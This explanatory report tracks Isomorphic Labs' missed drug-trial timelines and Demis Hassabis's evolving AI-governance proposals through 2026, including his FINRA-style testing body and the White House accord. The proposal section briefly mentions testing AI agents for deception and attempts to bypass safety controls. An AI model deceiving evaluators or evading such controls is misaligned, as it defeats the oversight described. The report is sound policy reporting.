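Isomorphic was therefore not trying to be first into the clinic when Hassabis spoke at Davos. He said that it would "hopefully" have some AI-designed drugs "in the clinical trials by the end of the year", and added, "That's the plan." The same week, he told Albergotti that the company had "over a dozen drug programs" and hoped to have its first drug in trials by then.

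Isomorphic Labs spent 2025 preparing for drug trials. On 31 March it announced $600 million of outside investment led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, and in June it appointed its first chief medical officer, the cancer specialist Ben Wolf. In July its president, Colin Murdoch, told Fortune (2025) that the company was hiring staff for trials and getting very close to starting them.

The promised drug trials did not begin in 2025. On 20 January 2026, again at Davos, Hassabis said he expected the first trials by the end of 2026, Reuters reported in *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026).

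According to Endpoints News, Hassabis has since explained the missed date by saying that he misspoke and had meant the date by which Isomorphic would choose its first preclinical candidate, a compound to put through laboratory and animal tests. Quartz (2026) reported in May that he had told Bloomberg he was referring to "pre-clinical trials", which had by then begun. The two versions are close, since a company chooses a compound shortly before it starts those tests.

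The explanation is hard to reconcile with what Hassabis said. He spoke of clinical trials on stage and to Albergotti, and the Financial Times interview produced similar reports, which circulated widely for a year. The explanation more plausibly describes the company's progress at the time. Safety tests usually take at least a year, so a company that had yet to choose its first compound in January 2025 had little chance of treating a patient by December.

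### The 2026 deadline

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs released a 27-page technical report on its drug design system, IsoDDE, which predicts how a drug sits in a protein, how tightly it binds, and where a protein has hidden pockets that a drug could use. The company said IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at the first task in a difficult test using cases unlike anything in the training data. Endpoints News reported success rates of 50% for IsoDDE and 23% for AlphaFold 3. The advantage was smaller on familiar cases, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

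Outside scientists were impressed and frustrated. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who is building open versions of AlphaFold, called Isomorphic's system "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" (*‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Scientific American), but complained that the company had revealed none of the details. Pat Walters, a computational chemist, told Endpoints News that Isomorphic had not explained how it separated training data from test data for its predictions of drug activity. If test cases had leaked into the training data, the scores would be too high. CASP's organisers chose the test for AlphaFold 2 and kept the answers secret, whereas Isomorphic ran these tests itself on a system that nobody else can use.

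Isomorphic still raised $2.1 billion in May, when Hassabis said the company had shown its approach to be "fundamentally sound". Isomorphic Labs (2026) also quoted its new president, Max Jaderberg, as saying the system had identified viable candidates "with unprecedented speed". The company did not name a drug or a disease. Later that month, Hassabis declined to give Fortune (2026) a timeline for trials.

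By autumn the end-of-2026 target was in doubt. On 2 November Jaderberg said that the work was still preclinical and the company was in its "first innings" (Dina, *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*, 2026). Two weeks later Isomorphic raised another $5 billion, bringing its total to more than $7.7 billion (pharmaphorum, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round*, 2026). It still had no drug in a clinical trial. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported "positive preclinical results" in cancer and immune disease but published no data with the announcement.

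Dina reported that Hassabis told Bloomberg the company had more than 20 programmes and was on track with its regulatory submissions, but he would not renew or revise the target. He said there would be more to announce in 2027. In January he had told Garfinkle that he wanted a system able to produce "maybe dozens of drugs each year", and in November he spoke of "hundreds".

A trial could in theory still begin before the end of December. An American trial can normally begin 30 days after the company applies, unless the regulator objects, and Isomorphic's evidence to Parliament mentions a new 14-day assessment for Phase 1 trials in Britain. But the company had not announced an application, a first drug or a date for treating anyone. Its next announcement, on 19 November, was a research partnership with the drug company MSD, known as Merck in the United States (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

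## International cooperation and safety standards, January 2025 to late 2026

Hassabis does not seem to have called for international safety standards at Davos in January 2025. Neither the "Folding Science" transcript nor the interview Albergotti published contains such a call. He may have raised the subject elsewhere that week, but the earliest clear record from 2025 is from Paris, three weeks later.

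He had already raised the idea in October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. He told the Guardian that governments should start with a scientific panel like the one that reviews climate research for the United Nations, then build up to a shared research laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics centre, and perhaps one day to an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). His silence at Davos is therefore weak evidence about his views, especially as most of the session was about biology.

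### Rules that most countries accept

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis told Axios (2025) that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it turns into a race. He said rules work only when most nations agree to them, because otherwise countries would compete with one another. He was not hopeful, and pointed to the world's poor record of cooperation on climate change. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, which critics had already faulted for containing no enforceable commitments.

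In Paris, Hassabis raised a problem that his later proposal tried to address, though he offered no specific plan at the time. Google had released much of its research openly, which he said made progress faster, but anyone can adapt an open model for harmful ends. He thought AI agents would be more dangerous in the wrong hands, but expected developers to build them anyway because they would be so useful.

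In April he told TIME that international standards should cover how developers build AI systems, what goals they give the systems and how they deploy them. By June he was stressing the obstacles again, saying that greater cooperation was necessary but "difficult" to achieve "in today's geopolitical context", according to an AFP report carried by ABS-CBN, *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025). Another version of the report, Geo.tv's *International agreement on AI 'hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025), adds that he wanted "smart, adaptable regulation".

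In a Bloomberg interview at Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause in AI development if every other company and country did too (summarised in Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age*, 2026). He said he thought so, though he did not expect that to happen. He had long hoped that, as AGI came close, the world's best researchers would work on the last steps together in a body like CERN, with help from philosophers, economists and social scientists. But he said it would be no use for one company, one country or even the whole West to do this unless the rest of the world agreed to at least some minimum standards.

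In the session recorded by Digital Watch that week, Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace might be better for society but would take coordination. Amodei argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would mainly be between companies like his and Hassabis's, which could come to an agreement. Hassabis, by contrast, wanted China to take part.

A month later, at an AI summit in India, Hassabis said there had to be some international cooperation, "or maybe at least minimum standards". According to Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*, he doubted that existing institutions were strong enough for a technology that would cross borders and affect almost everyone. He was asking for less than he had in Paris, where he spoke of rules that most nations would accept.

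### The July 2026 proposal

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to let a US Commerce Department centre review their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). In June the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

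On 14 July, Hassabis published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by brokerage firms, that polices those firms under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would likewise provide most of the new body's funding, which would have to cover specialist staff and large amounts of computing power.

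The body would first decide which models to test by setting thresholds on a group of benchmarks, which it would update as AI improved. Any model above the thresholds would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from and whether or not its developer released it openly. Less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

The body would then test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help where national security was involved. Tests of agents could look for deception and attempts to bypass safety controls. The AI companies would help design the first tests, but Hassabis wanted the body to eventually write its own and keep them secret from the companies, so that nobody could train a model to pass. It might revise the tests every three months.

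Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". This wording sets a maximum length for the review, so a company could submit its model a week before launch. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gave the period as "at least 30 days", which would be a much stricter rule.

In this first stage the body could not stop a release. But once its tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis did not specify who would decide that the tests were ready, or what would count as failing. The requirement would not prevent a company from training a dangerous model and using it internally. Under his plan, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies "if deemed necessary", but he did not specify who would decide that either.

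Openly released models would be the hardest to control. A Chinese company could fail or skip the test and still publish its model on a foreign website, where Americans could download it. American regulators could stop cloud companies from offering the model commercially, but they could do little about private copies.

In the interview with Axios, Hassabis said he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board. The essay says only that the board should include independent experts. He hoped the body would be working before the end of 2026. He had already briefed the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival companies, who he said agreed with the general direction.

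Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared Hassabis's proposal with those of Amodei and Altman. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from its first day. Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the IAEA. Altman's plan was closer than Hassabis's to the worldwide oversight that Hassabis had described in 2023.

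### Support and objections

Kahn reported that the plan quickly won support from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and qualified praise from Altman and Musk. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had generally opposed regulation, preferred the plan to direct government control. Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

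Critics were more worried about FINRA itself. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Kahn cites a more specific example from SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits. FINRA had gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted". In the first year it gave the label to none, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it.

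An AI standards body might be even more dependent on its members, because few companies build frontier models and those companies employ many of the people who can test them. An independent board would help, but the body would still need the companies' money and, at first, their advice on the tests.

Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones and independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. The lack of a roadmap is a real weakness in the plan, which sets no date or defined trigger for making the tests compulsory. If the companies helped to decide when the tests were ready, they could delay that step indefinitely.

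### Why an American body

Hassabis had said in Paris that rules had to be international, and at Davos in 2026 that action by one country would be no use by itself. Six months later he asked the United States to act first. Barbara Kellerman, who writes about leadership, thought he had concluded that it was better to start in one country than not at all. In his essay, Hassabis described the American body as "a strong starting point" for shared international standards, and he wanted it to test foreign models too. Kellerman's description of the initiative in *AI* as "entirely American" leaves out this part of the essay.

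The change looks mostly like a concession to politics. Hassabis had been complaining about the lack of international cooperation for well over a year, and Brookings (2026) described a widening divide between the United States and China at that summer's AI summits. His plan also suited an administration that disliked government licensing, because the plan began with voluntary tests and left industry to pay. Sebastian Mallaby, author of a book about DeepMind, argued in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that Europe would have to follow the American lead in any case.

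In July, however, Hassabis did not ask for the CERN-like laboratory he had earlier envisioned, where researchers would build AGI together. Rival companies would instead build it separately, and the standards body would test the results. He may still want a joint laboratory.

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why China would heed an American standards body. One possible reason is access to American customers. Kahn compares the plan with drug regulation, in which many countries rely heavily on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration. But he also points out that a government that built a powerful model for its own armed forces would not care about selling it in the United States. The plan could raise standards for commercial AI around the world without affecting such a model.

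### The White House accord

The government adopted its own testing arrangement within weeks. In early August, Google and other leading companies agreed to a voluntary framework under which the government could review frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the public would not see the terms for the time being. According to Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, companies could submit models up to 30 days before release, the same period as in Hassabis's plan, and the threshold for testing was classified.

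On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Pichai signed for Google. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent outside auditor. An independent committee of the company's board should oversee all three.

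| Arrangement | Who checks the model | When | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 framework | US government | Up to 30 days before release | None made public |
| September 2026 accord | The company, an outside auditor and a board committee | During training and deployment | None outside the company |
| Hassabis's plan, first stage | Standards body funded mainly by industry | Up to 30 days before release | None |
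| Hassabis's plan, second stage | The same body | Before deployment in the US | Yes, for the US market |

The accord goes further than Hassabis's plan by covering training as well as release, but it is weaker in most other respects. It has no common test that every model must pass, and it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that laws might eventually follow, but Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

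Mascellino reports that the six signatories will also hold regular meetings to work out common safety standards. Companies elsewhere, including those in China, were not part of the accord.

### Warnings and second thoughts in late 2026

In Dublin on 14 October 2026, Hassabis described that year's hacking incidents involving AI agents as "early warning shots". He thought more serious incidents could follow within a year or two, and said that companies and governments both had to do more about security, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reported that he also wanted to balance regulating AI with seizing its opportunities.

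About a week later, Kanchwala quoted him as saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and reported that he opposed writing rules before people understood the technology better. The quotation fits his July plan well enough, since voluntary tests that change every few months are a way to avoid writing bad rules into law. Kanchwala's paraphrase is harder to reconcile with the plan. In July he had warned that AI was advancing faster than people's understanding of it, and if that continued, people who waited to understand AI before writing rules would never write them. The quotation is better evidence of his view than the paraphrase.

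On 1 December he reposted a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called the regulation and governance of AI "very important". Burnham had warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human instruction. Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026) claims in its headline that Hassabis called for joint global control of AI risks. The article itself says only that he supports human oversight, evolving safety standards and cooperation between governments, in words so close to Burnham's that some may not be Hassabis's own.

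### Google's record

Carmi Levy, a technology analyst quoted by Kahn, called the July plan a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry determined to race ahead. Hassabis has asked for restraint while helping to lead one of the main competitors, and Google has sometimes loosened its own commitments or been slow to meet them.

On 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit opened, Google dropped a pledge it had made in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. They argued that democracies should lead in the global competition to develop AI, and promised human oversight and respect for international law. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that the armed forces would not use DeepMind's technology.

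Hassabis told TIME that April that he had not compromised his principles. He said the world had become more dangerous, and that nobody could take for granted that democratic values would prevail. This is a serious argument for working with democratic governments on defence, but it is also the kind of reasoning he had warned about in Paris, where he said competition between countries would make AI harder to keep safe.

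The dispute over Google's safety reports is smaller but more awkward for Hassabis. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. At a summit in Seoul the year before, the company had signed commitments to be open about the risks of its frontier models. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking those commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. It had earlier explained that the March version was experimental, though the public could already use it. In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis listed publishing such reports among the practices he expected of leading AI companies.

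When accused of racing, Hassabis generally answers that one company cannot end the race by dropping out. He has also said he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory longer and produce more systems like AlphaFold first. His argument reasonably explains why Google keeps building more capable models, since its rivals would carry on without it. It does not explain a late safety report, which Google could have published on time without falling behind anyone. Compulsory testing before release would take that choice away from both Google and its competitors.
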